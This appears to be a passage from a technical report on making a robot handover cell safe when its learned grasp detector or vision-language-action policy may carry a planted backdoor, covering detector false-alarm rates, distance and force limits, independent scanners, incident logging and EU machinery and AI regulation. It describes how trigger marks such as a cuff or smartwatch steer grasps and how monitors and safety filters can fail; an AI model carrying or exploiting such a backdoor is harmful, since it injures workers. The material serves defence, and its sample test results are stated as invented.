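| Rates assumed | False alarms per shift | False alarms per year | Triggers caught per year | Share of alarms that are real |
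|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoBA, new tasks | 34 | 8,569 | 8.3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| GoBA, familiar tasks | 2.4 | 600 | 9.5 | 1 in 64 |
| Same detection as for new tasks, with one false alarm in 100,000 | 0.004 | 1 | 8.3 | 9 in 10 |

Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that detects intruders in computer networks. He concluded that the false alarm rate, more than the detection rate, limits how useful such software can be, and that the false alarm rate may have to be as low as 1 in 100,000. To show that a robot's detector has a rate that low, the firm would need about 300,000 harmless handovers without a false alarm, which would take three years in this cell.

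The yearly average is too pessimistic in one respect, because triggers may not be spread evenly over the year. If somebody wears a marked cuff for a whole shift and it faces the camera clearly in 20 handovers, the detector would catch about 17 of them and raise about 33 false alarms in the day's other handovers. A third of that day's alarms would be real. The daily total, usually 34 give or take about 6, would rise to about 49, and most of the extra alarms would come from the person wearing the mark. The firm should therefore keep the image from every alarm and record who was handing over the part, even if nobody has time to investigate each alarm when it happens.

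## Keeping people safe when the vision is wrong

Any detector will miss some faults, so the handover cell also needs protection that works when the vision model is wrong and no alarm sounds. This protection uses measured distance, speed and force to limit the arm's movement, whatever grasp target the model outputs.

*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) describes the four methods in ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work near people. The robot can stop while a person is in its area, let a person guide it by hand, keep away from people, or limit the force of any contact. The handover cell needs the last two methods.

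### Keeping a distance

A robot that keeps its distance has to begin stopping while the person is still far enough away. The specification adds up six distances:

$$S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* expresses the first three distances in terms of speeds and times. The table applies this to an arm that moves at 1.0 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and takes 0.3 seconds to brake. The other three distances are assumptions.

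| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | Person's travel until the arm has stopped | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s | 0.64 m |
| $S_r$ | Arm's travel while it reacts | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| $S_s$ | Arm's travel while it brakes steadily | ½ × 1.0 m/s × 0.3 s | 0.15 m |
| $C$ | How far a hand can get past the sensor before it registers | Assumed | 0.20 m |
| $Z_d$ | Error in the person's position | Assumed | 0.10 m |
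| $Z_r$ | Error in the arm's position | Assumed | 0.01 m |
| $S$ | Required distance | | 1.20 m |

The specification assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s if no sensor measures the person's speed, and 2.0 m/s at distances below half a metre. For sensors that use light beams, another standard sets $C$ at $8(d-14)$ millimetres, where $d$ is the size of the smallest object the sensor can detect. An allowance of 0.20 m therefore corresponds to a sensor that can detect objects as small as 39 mm across.

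*Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* points out that a slower arm needs less room because it also stops sooner. With the same braking force, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s would need 0.80 m, and one moving at 0.25 m/s would need 0.62 m. The firm should measure these distances from the tip of whatever the arm is holding. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* includes the tool and attached parts in the space that a stopping robot may sweep through. If the vision model misjudges the length of a part, the estimate of that space will be wrong too, so it's safer to assume the longest part the cell handles.

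The arm can keep these distances while it fetches and stores parts, but during the handover the firm has to accept that the gripper may touch a person.

### Making contact harmless

ISO/TS 15066 sets limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body. Pressure matters as well as force because the same force does more damage over a smaller area. A force of 20 newtons, roughly the weight of two litres of water, produces a pressure of 5 N/cm² through a flat pad of 4 cm² and 2,000 N/cm² through a point of 1 mm².

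To estimate a safe speed, engineers can treat the contact as a spring of stiffness $k$. If all the energy of the impact goes into the spring, the force stays below $F_{\max}$ as long as

$$v \le \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu}=\frac{1}{m_{\text{hand}}}+\frac{1}{m_{\text{arm}}}.$$

For example, with a limit of 150 newtons, a stiffness of 75,000 N/m, a hand of 0.6 kg and an arm with an effective mass of 5 kg, the speed limit is about 0.75 m/s if the hand can recoil freely. If the hand is against a table and can't move, $\mu$ rises to 5 kg and the speed limit drops to about 0.25 m/s. The motors can also keep pushing after the impact, so the arm needs a force limit as well as a speed limit.

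An estimate like this doesn't replace a measurement on the real arm. Bricher and Müller set their robot to stop when the external torque at any joint exceeded 20 newton-metres, then measured ten collisions at each of five speeds. When the arm moved towards a person, force determined the speed limit. When it moved vertically and could squeeze a body part, pressure mattered too.

The gripper needs its own force limit. When its two fingers close on a worker's thumb, they push in opposite directions and the forces cancel, so the sensors in the arm's joints may register almost nothing.

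### Slowing down as the margin shrinks

Between the open workspace and the point of contact, a control barrier function can reduce the arm's speed gradually. Let $h$ be the margin, which is the measured distance to the person minus the distance the arm must keep. The rule is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h,$$

where $\gamma$ is a gain that the engineer chooses. If the person stands still, the arm may approach at a speed of at most $\gamma h$. With a margin of 0.3 m and a gain of 1 per second, the limit is 0.3 m/s. An arm that always moves as fast as the rule allows would have 0.11 m of margin left after one second and 0.04 m after two, and would never quite use it up. If the person's hand moves towards the arm at 0.5 m/s when the margin is 0.3 m, the arm has to back away at 0.2 m/s.

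Filters of this kind override or correct the policy's commands, as Zhang and colleagues explain, so they work with any policy, including one with a backdoor. But they need the correct distance. If the true margin is 0.3 m and a vision model overstates the distance by 0.3 m, the filter calculates a margin of 0.6 m and allows 0.6 m/s, twice the proper limit. The permitted speed falls as the arm approaches, but an arm moving at that speed would still use up the true margin in 0.7 seconds, and the filter would then still allow it to approach at 0.3 m/s.

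### Which sensor should measure the distance

The distance between the robot and nearby people should come from a sensor that doesn't depend on the learned vision model. In *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring*, Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues (2012) used laser scanners to measure the position and speed of people or any other moving objects, and stopped the robot when the distance was too small. These scanners don't have to recognise a person. A glove with an unfamiliar pattern reflects the laser much as any other glove does, and the scanner has no learned response that a mark planted on a cuff could trigger.

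The scanner also slows the arm for a passing trolley. Bricher and Müller replaced it with learned models that recognise people in camera images, and their best model shortened the robot's work cycle by more than 15%. However, they tested only one person on one task, and they stress that their system is not certified or ready for use. The delay in the learned systems added as much as 1.4 m to the required distance between the person and the robot, and in some poses the models didn't recognise the person at all. The software also discarded implausibly small distance readings as errors, so it might ignore a hand right in front of the lens.

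A firm can still use a learned person detector if its output can only reduce the arm's speed below the limit set by the scanner. The scanner, its controller and the brakes together perform a safety function, meaning a protective function engineered to a stated reliability, and the firm will need evidence that they achieve it.

A second camera doesn't necessarily provide an independent check. If both cameras feed the same model, the model may miss a glove in both images. Two different models can also share a fault if they learned from the same poisoned images or use the same downloaded encoder. A backup that uses the same depth camera can share faults in the raw distance image. The smartwatch that Li and colleagues used as a trigger is reflective and leaves a hole in that image, so the backup would have a hole in the same place.

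Suppose a cell does 400 handovers a shift, the grasp detector chooses a hand in 1 of every 100, and a backup misses 1 in 20 of these errors. If the backup's misses are unrelated to the detector's errors, a dangerous grasp gets through once in 2,000 handovers, or about once every five shifts. If a shared fault makes the backup miss every error, the cell has four dangerous grasps a shift, the same as with no backup.

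### How far the arm moves before an alarm

An alarm from a backdoor detector comes too late to replace these limits. *TMT* needed an average of 5.68 decisions to detect DropVLA on new tasks, which takes about 2.3 seconds if the policy makes a decision every 0.4 seconds. An arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels 0.57 m in that time, before it begins to react to the alarm. To travel no more than 5 cm before the alarm, the arm would have to move at about 2 cm/s.

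### Harms that stay within every limit

A robot can injure someone without moving too fast, coming too close or pressing too hard. Li and colleagues describe dangerous grasps that include passing a person a knife blade, a drill bit or a cup of hot water. The arm may move slowly and gently while doing any of these. A force limit designed for a padded gripper doesn't apply to a blade. A filter for joint positions, torque and force also wouldn't stop a robot from inserting a battery the wrong way round, an example from Zhang and colleagues.

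People use their knowledge of what objects are for when they hand them over. They hold a screwdriver by the handle to use it, but by the metal shaft to pass it on, so that the other person can take the handle. *Object Handovers* (2020) observes that robots did not yet have this understanding. VLAs have improved much since then, but a policy that usually offers the handle can still have a backdoor that makes it offer the blade.

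The most reliable remedy may be to change the objects instead of the software, because this works even if every camera fails. The firm can keep knives out of the cell, cover blades, put lids on hot drinks and store tools in a rack that lets the gripper reach only the safe end.

### A second model that can veto a grasp

*Safety-optimized Strategy for Grasp Detection in High-clutter Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and Chong, 2024) describes an earlier attempt at the separate vision module that Li and colleagues suggested as a defence. The researchers first tested an unattacked grasp detector. With a hand in plain view above a pile of objects, the detector put its best grasp on the hand in 84 of 100 tests. Ordinary training on objects had evidently not taught it to avoid people.

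They then added a program that searches the image for a square printed marker. While the marker is in view, the arm halts, whatever the grasp detector has chosen. This protected the hand in 83 of 100 tests. That's a large improvement, but the protection failed in the other 17 tests, and a person who forgets the marker has no protection. It would be safer to fix the marker to the table and let the arm move only while the camera can read it. A hand over the marker, a dirty lens or a broken cable would then stop the arm. Either version suits a worker who reaches in to clear a jam, but neither suits tasks where the robot must take a part from a person's hand, because the arm would halt when the hand came near.

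Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping*, block grasps in only part of the image. Their software inserts a computed pattern over the person's hand in the image, which lowers the grasp scores of nearby objects, and then sets the scores on the hand itself to zero. In tests on a real arm, a hand moved to within half a centimetre of the target, withdrew and came back. The arm had to turn away, return and turn away again, which it did in 23 of 25 attempts with a pattern fitted to the hand's shape and in 21 of 25 with a simpler pattern.

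This works well for a robot that picks parts from a table beside a person. In a handover, it would steer the gripper away from the part it is supposed to take, so the firm could use only the step that sets the hand's scores to zero. Both steps also rely on a pretrained model to find the hand, so the veto does nothing if that model misses a gloved hand.

A module can block a blade-first handover only if it can locate both the blade and the person. For a cell with ten tools, the firm could mark the permitted grasp area on each tool and have the module reject any grasp outside it. The firm should train the module on its own images, starting from a different encoder from the one the robot's main vision system uses. The arm should stop if the module doesn't recognise the tool.

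### What the arm should do after an alarm

Stopping is usually the right response to an alarm, but not always.

| Situation | Response that could injure | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Empty arm moving near a person | Continuing at full speed | Slow down, then stop |
| Gripper closed on a finger | Stopping with the gripper shut | Open the gripper and keep the arm still |
| Hand trapped between arm and table | Locking the brakes | Back away slowly |
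| Heavy part above somebody's feet | Opening the gripper | Hold the part and call a person |
| Cup of hot water in the gripper | Stopping abruptly | Slow down gently, keep the cup level and call a person |

The controller can tell these situations apart by the load on the arm, and shouldn't use the suspect camera to do so. If the worker is still supporting the part, the arm carries almost no weight, and opening the gripper is fairly safe. Once the arm carries the full weight, the gripper should stay closed. The same signal could stop a backdoor from making the robot drop objects. If the gripper's controller keeps it closed until a table or a person has taken the weight, a heavy part stays in the gripper even if nobody has detected the backdoor.

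The load alone can't determine the safe response in every case. A worker may have a finger trapped under a heavy part that the arm is already carrying, so there should be a manual release within reach of their free hand. When the arm backs away, it should retrace its last movement, because a new path would depend on the camera. It should move at low speed and low force, and the force limit must stay active because somebody may have since stepped into the old path.

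The response should also depend on which device raised the alarm. The scanner should stop the arm, but a backdoor detector with 34 false alarms a shift, the number calculated earlier for new tasks, can hardly do the same. The firm loses less than three minutes a shift if each alarm slows the arm for an extra five seconds, but 68 minutes if each one stops the arm until a supervisor has spent two minutes checking it. A reasonable compromise seems to be to slow the arm briefly for a single alarm and stop it for several alarms in a row or for any alarm close to a hand.

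### Whether people can predict the arm

People beside the robot also protect themselves, for instance by pulling a hand away in time, and they can do this better if they know what the arm is about to do. Rosenberger and colleagues note that bad experiences and subjective impressions make people less willing to cooperate with robots. In an eight-hour shift, 34 false alarms would mean an interruption about every 14 minutes. Workers who see no reason for the interruptions may start pulling at a part the gripper is still holding.

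Bricher and Müller tested four learned detectors. Two performed poorly when something partly hid the person, so the robot slowed down and its cycle times varied more. Xie and colleagues avoid emergency stops by sending the arm to another object. This saves time, but a sudden change of target could be harder for a person to follow than a stop.

Showing workers the arm's next movement might help. A lamp could show whether the arm is waiting, approaching or stopped, and a projector could shine a spot of light on the chosen grasp point, so that a worker notices if it lands on her glove. A policy that carries out 0.8 seconds of movement at a time can give at most 0.8 seconds' notice, and a hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels 40 cm in that time. The signal should come from the commands sent to the motors, because the policy's description of its plan may be wrong. A reassuring lamp may also encourage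 people to stand closer than they should.

The firm can measure whether a signal works by showing workers recordings of the arm that stop at random moments, asking where it will go next, and comparing their answers with and without the signal. It should also ask how much they trust the arm, since workers who predict its movements badly but trust it completely are in the most danger.

### What to record and keep after an incident

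Investigators can't tell what caused an injury or a near miss from the arm's movement alone, so the robot has to record other data too, with every device on the same clock.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Original camera and distance images | What was in view, including any mark or object |
| Model outputs and monitor scores | Which grasp the model chose, and whether an alarm was close |
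| Scanner distances, forces, speeds and motor commands | Whether the independent limits worked |
| Hashes of the model, software and settings | Which version was running |
| Spoken or written instructions | Whether a word could have been the trigger |
| Gloves, tools, parts and lighting | How the scene differed from the training images |

A colour and distance image of 640 by 480 pixels takes about 1.5 megabytes uncompressed. At ten images a second, an eight-hour shift would fill about 440 gigabytes. The firm could instead keep one image from each of the 400 handovers, which takes about 0.6 gigabytes a shift, and a rolling recording of the last minute of full video. The system should save that minute and the one after it whenever there is an alarm, a hard contact or a press of the stop button. Since the images show workers, the firm should limit who can view them and how long it keeps them.

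Once the injured person has received help, someone should photograph the scene and keep the gloves, stickers and parts that were in the robot's view. Because a restart may overwrite the logs, the firm should copy them before restarting the robot and compute a hash of each copy. It should also preserve the exact model and training files, and wait to retrain the model until investigators have finished with the original.

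Investigators can then run the saved images through the saved model. If it makes the same wrong choice, they can repeat the scene with an artificial hand, remove one object at a time to find the one that causes the error, and search the training data for that object. If the saved model chooses a safe grasp from the same images, they should check whether the robot was running that version, and whether something changed the images before they reached the model or the commands after they left it.

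## The evidence that standards and law ask for

The scanner, the brakes and the force limits protect a worker only if they work almost every time, and the firm has to show that they do. International standards describe how to show this for ordinary machinery, but the standards for learned models are far less developed. European law is changing while those standards are still being developed.

### What the robot standard covers

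ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, was updated in 2025. According to RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025), Part 1 is for robot manufacturers and Part 2 is for the integrators who build robots into working cells. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) describes the robot in Part 1 as an incomplete machine, since an arm on its own has no gripper, parts or workplace. A supplier's certificate for the arm therefore doesn't cover the handover. The integrator has to assess the cell's risks under Part 2, which emphasises this assessment, according to The Robot Report.

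The new Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, as a robot maker explains in Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists the other main changes. Part 1 now sorts robots into two classes with different requirements for safety functions, and includes requirements, formerly in ISO/TS 15066, for robots that work close to people. It also covers cybersecurity, but only as far as it affects the robot's safety.

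That would include an intruder who raises the arm's speed limit over the network. A labelling contractor who poisons images doesn't break into anything, so a firm could follow every ordinary network security rule and still train a backdoored model.

### Reliability in failures per hour

ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions into five performance levels by how often they fail dangerously, for example by not stopping a robot arm when a person comes too close. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 made level d the default for robots.

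The last two columns of the table show how much testing each level would require if testing were the only evidence. As with the handover trials, showing at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $\lambda$ per hour takes about $3/\lambda$ hours without a failure. A cell that runs one shift a day works 2,000 hours a year.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Years for one cell |
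|---|---|---|---|
| a | Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 |
| b | Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 150 |
| c | Below 3 in 1 million | 1 million | 500 |
| d | Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,500 |
| e | Below 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 15,000 |

Nobody tests a scanner for 1,500 years. Engineers calculate the rate instead, from the failure rates of the components and the way they are connected. Suppose a stop function has two separate channels, either of which can stop the arm, and each fails dangerously once in 50 years of continuous operation, or $2.3\times10^{-6}$ times an hour. A check every eight hours finds any channel that has failed. If the channels fail independently, both are out of action together only about once in 24 billion hours. But some faults, such as a power surge, can disable both at once. If 5% of failures are of this kind, the rate is

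$$0.05 \times 2.3\times10^{-6} \approx 1.1\times10^{-7} \text{ per hour},$$

which is within level d. Nearly all of it comes from the shared faults. (The standard's own method is more cautious than this, and also sets requirements for the design process.)

The calculation works because components wear out at measured rates. A network that mistakes a grey glove for a bracket hasn't worn out, and it will make the same mistake whenever it gets the same image. For two networks trained on the same images, the share of failures common to both could be close to 100% instead of 5%.

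### A learned person detector as a safety function

Suppose a manufacturer wants a learned person detector, rather than a laser scanner, to stop the arm. The camera and computer could reach level d by the usual calculation, but that wouldn't show how often the network fails to detect a person. Testing would have to establish that rate. The cell does 50 handovers an hour, so level d allows one dangerous miss in 50 million handovers. If 30,000 trials go by without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is still one in 10,000 handovers, or one every 200 hours, which is 5,000 times what level d allows.

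A manufacturer with 1,500 identical cells could collect three million hours in a year. This is the best case for learned safety functions, and it is not unrealistic for a successful product. But somebody would have to notice every miss, the cells would have to be typical of future ones, and the manufacturer could not retrain the network during that time.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable Person Detection* concludes that technical and legal obstacles still keep AI out of safety-critical settings. The institute has developed a person detector for factories and describes how to build evidence for such a detector, using a life cycle taken from ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. A paper on the same work by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026), *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, also treats safe operation beside workers as something developers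 have to demonstrate.

Some products have certificates, but for easier jobs. LUIS Technology's *LUIS EDGE AI® CAMERA* advertises a deep-learning camera with configurable warning zones and a certificate under GS-Bau-70, a German test scheme from the construction sector. The company's *World innovation* describes a second camera, which detects people around commercial vehicles and mobile machinery. The company claims ASIL-B, the second-lowest of four automotive safety levels, for this camera's communication, but names no certificate for the detection itself. A buyer who sees "ASIL-B" in a brochure could easily assume that it covers detection too.

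We know of no learned detector certified at level d for stopping a robot arm near people. One may exist, since manufacturers don't publish every certificate. A firm offered such a detector should ask for the certificate and check the function it covers, the level, and the conditions of use.

### Guidance and standards in preparation

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, is a technical report that covers AI used inside a safety function, AI used to design safety functions, and conventional safety functions for equipment that an AI system controls. The scanner in the handover cell belongs to the last group. Nemko Digital's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* stresses that the report offers guidance and contains no mandatory requirements, so a supplier's claim to "comply with TR 5469" means little.

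Its successor, TS 22440, covers the same uses. According to BSI, it includes details on machine learning and discusses in general terms how security threats can affect safety. Part 3, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. IEC's draft standard *Varnost strojev* (2026), catalogued under its Slovenian title, is meant to relate sensors that protect people to the established reliability levels.

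Robots that balance need their own standard because a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on somebody, whereas an arm bolted to the floor usually becomes safer when it stops. According to ISO's proposal for the new standard, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance. The new standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), is at the committee draft stage. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so the standard could appear around mid-2028.

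Another committee draft, ISO's *Humanoid robot datasets*, sets quality, security and privacy requirements for training, validation and test data, from planning to disposal. It is the closest thing to a standard for the data checks described earlier, but it covers only humanoid robots.

### The Machinery Regulation

In the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. According to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, there is no transition period, so all machinery that reaches the market from that date must follow the regulation.

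A firm that builds the handover cell for its own use counts as its manufacturer, so these duties fall on the firm itself:

| Duty | Possible evidence for the cell |
|---|---|
| Identify safety-critical software and data, and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption | A list of the model, controller program and scanner settings, with hashes and restricted access |
| Show at any time which software the machine needs to operate safely | A version display on the controller |
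| Collect evidence of any change to the software or its configuration | A log that operators cannot edit |
| Keep a record of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload | An archive outside the cell |
| Build control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties | Network tests, and trials with added marks and objects |
| Prevent changes to settings or rules, including during learning, that could cause a hazard | Speed and force limits in a controller that the model cannot alter |
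| Prevent held objects from falling | A gripper that opens only when something supports the part |

The requirement to protect against corruption fits a finished machine better than its training data, because a firm can guard a model's weights perfectly after somebody has poisoned them during training. The duty to withstand malicious attempts may go further, because a person who brings a trigger into the robot's view is trying to create a hazard. Lawyers will have to decide whether such an attempt is "reasonably foreseeable", but it would be hard to call the idea unforeseeable when so many demonstrations have been published.

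Extra requirements apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour". They must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Software-based safety systems in these machines must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year.

Manufacturers must have some products examined by a notified body, an independent organisation that EU countries authorise to assess products, rather than simply declaring that the products comply. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of such products, including safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partially self-evolving behaviour. The Machinery Expert Group (2026) confirms that this assessment is obligatory.

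It is less clear whether a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory is "self-evolving". The official guide to the regulation was still in preparation in April 2026, so a manufacturer of a learned person detector should ask a notified body early whether the term applies. A grasp detector with no protective role probably falls outside the category either way.

A certificate would also cover less than a buyer might assume. When a machine contains a self-evolving safety system, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) limits this assessment to the embedded system, and the manufacturer remains responsible for the rest of the machine. Certificates last at most five years, which is a long time for a model that its supplier may update every few months.

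### What the Omnibus changed

Article 15 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to manipulated training data (such as poisoned demonstrations), manipulated pretrained components (such as backdoored vision encoders), and inputs designed to make the model make mistakes (such as printed patches).

For robots, however, it no longer applies directly. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), numbered 2026/1744 in the final text cited by the European Parliament (2026), moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few provisions apply. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. EUROGIP's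 *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* presents the change as a way to avoid overlapping rules.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses listed in the act itself |
| 11 December 2027 | Main duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for AI in other regulated products; latest date for the new AI requirements for machinery |

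For about a year and a half, the Machinery Regulation may apply without any specific duty to look for poisoned training data. After that, the new requirements will still cover only high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk only if it is a product or a safety component of one, and that product needs third-party assessment. Under the Omnibus, software used only for convenience or automation isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger people.

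These requirements therefore probably won't apply to the grasp detector in the cell, because using the detector doesn't mean the cell must be assessed by a notified body. A firm that waits until poisoning checks are legally required might never do them, even though the detector's output determines where the gripper closes.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products with digital elements, including most networked robots. Manufacturers must already report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027 they must also sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and supply security updates. A planted trigger would probably count as a vulnerability under the act's broad definition. Under the Omnibus, an AI system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity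 part of Article 15. But general software security evidence shouldn't replace a check of the training data.

### The United States and China

The US has adopted the new ISO 10218 as the national standard R15.06-2025, according to AI CERTs. The standard is voluntary, and the workplace safety agency OSHA has no regulation specific to robots. OSHA relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machines, so US employers have no equivalent of the European list of duties on software corruption.

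China's robot standards GB 11291.1 and GB 11291.2 are based on earlier editions of ISO 10218. A firm that installs a robot cell in China should check which edition applies and whether newer rules on AI or data security cover the cell. Much of the evidence on distance, force and stopping should be useful in all three places, because the standards share a source.

### A safety argument for the handover cell

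A safety argument links each claim about the robot to the evidence for it. The main claim for the cell is that a worker will not be injured during normal work, even if the grasp detector chooses the worst possible point. (The test results in the table are invented.)

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Change that reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm keeps its distance except during a handover | Level d calculation for scanner, controller and brakes; measured stopping distances with the longest part | A hand above or below the scanner's beam | Higher speed, longer parts, or a moved bench or scanner |
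| Contact during a handover does not injure | Force and pressure measurements for arm and gripper; a gripper motor too weak to exceed the limit | A hand trapped in a position that nobody measured | New gripper, pads, parts or speed |
| Heavy parts do not fall on people | 300 commands to open the gripper under load, with no release | Oily parts that slip out of a closed gripper | New parts or gripper |
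| The cell contains nothing sharp or hot | A list of permitted parts; covers on edges | Somebody brings in a knife | Any new part or tool |
| The grasp detector rarely chooses a hand | 3,000 power-off handovers without a grasp near a finger; tests with added objects; data records | Unknown triggers; untested gloves | New weights, camera, lamps, gloves or data source |
| The cell runs the model that the firm tested | A hash check at every start | Poison already in the model when the firm computed the hash | A failed check or an unexplained log entry |

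The claim about the grasp detector is the weakest, since 3,000 error-free trials are still consistent with up to 0.4 bad grasps a shift. The claims about distance, contact, falling parts and sharp objects therefore have to hold even if it is false.

The firm can test this without knowing any trigger. Engineers disconnect the grasp detector and, at every handover, send the arm a grasp point on an artificial hand. The arm moves at the highest permitted speed while sensors record the force and pressure. The engineers also send commands to open the gripper at the wrong moment. The worst a backdoor in the grasp detector can do is output the most harmful grasp point, so the test covers both planted and accidental errors. The test is harder for a VLA, which controls the whole movement and can cause harm in more ways.

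If every measurement stays within the limits, the firm can reasonably approve the cell. A marked cuff might still lead the gripper to a worker's wrist 20 times in a shift. That would be unpleasant and a good reason to stop work, but it shouldn't injure her. If any measurement exceeds a limit, the worker's safety depends on the camera. The firm should then slow the arm, weaken the gripper or put a table between the worker and the arm, even if this reduces productivity somewhat.

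If the supplier later sends new weights that recognise more kinds of gloves, the evidence on distance and contact remains valid, provided that the update changes nothing else. The firm has to repeat the 3,000 trials, the scan, the tests with added objects and the calibration of any monitor, and keep the old model running until this work is finished.

The law may not require any of this. Under the Machinery Regulation, a digital change is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer didn't plan for it and it creates or increases a risk that requires certain new protective measures. Installing new weights in a cell whose safeguards don't depend on the camera would probably not qualify. The firm should reopen the claim about the grasp detector anyway, even if the supplier calls the update minor.

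It should do the same after a near miss, a lasting rise in alarms, or the discovery of poisoned examples in a dataset that the supplier used. In that last case, nothing in the cell has changed, and the firm can tell that the discovery concerns its robot only by checking its list of data sources.
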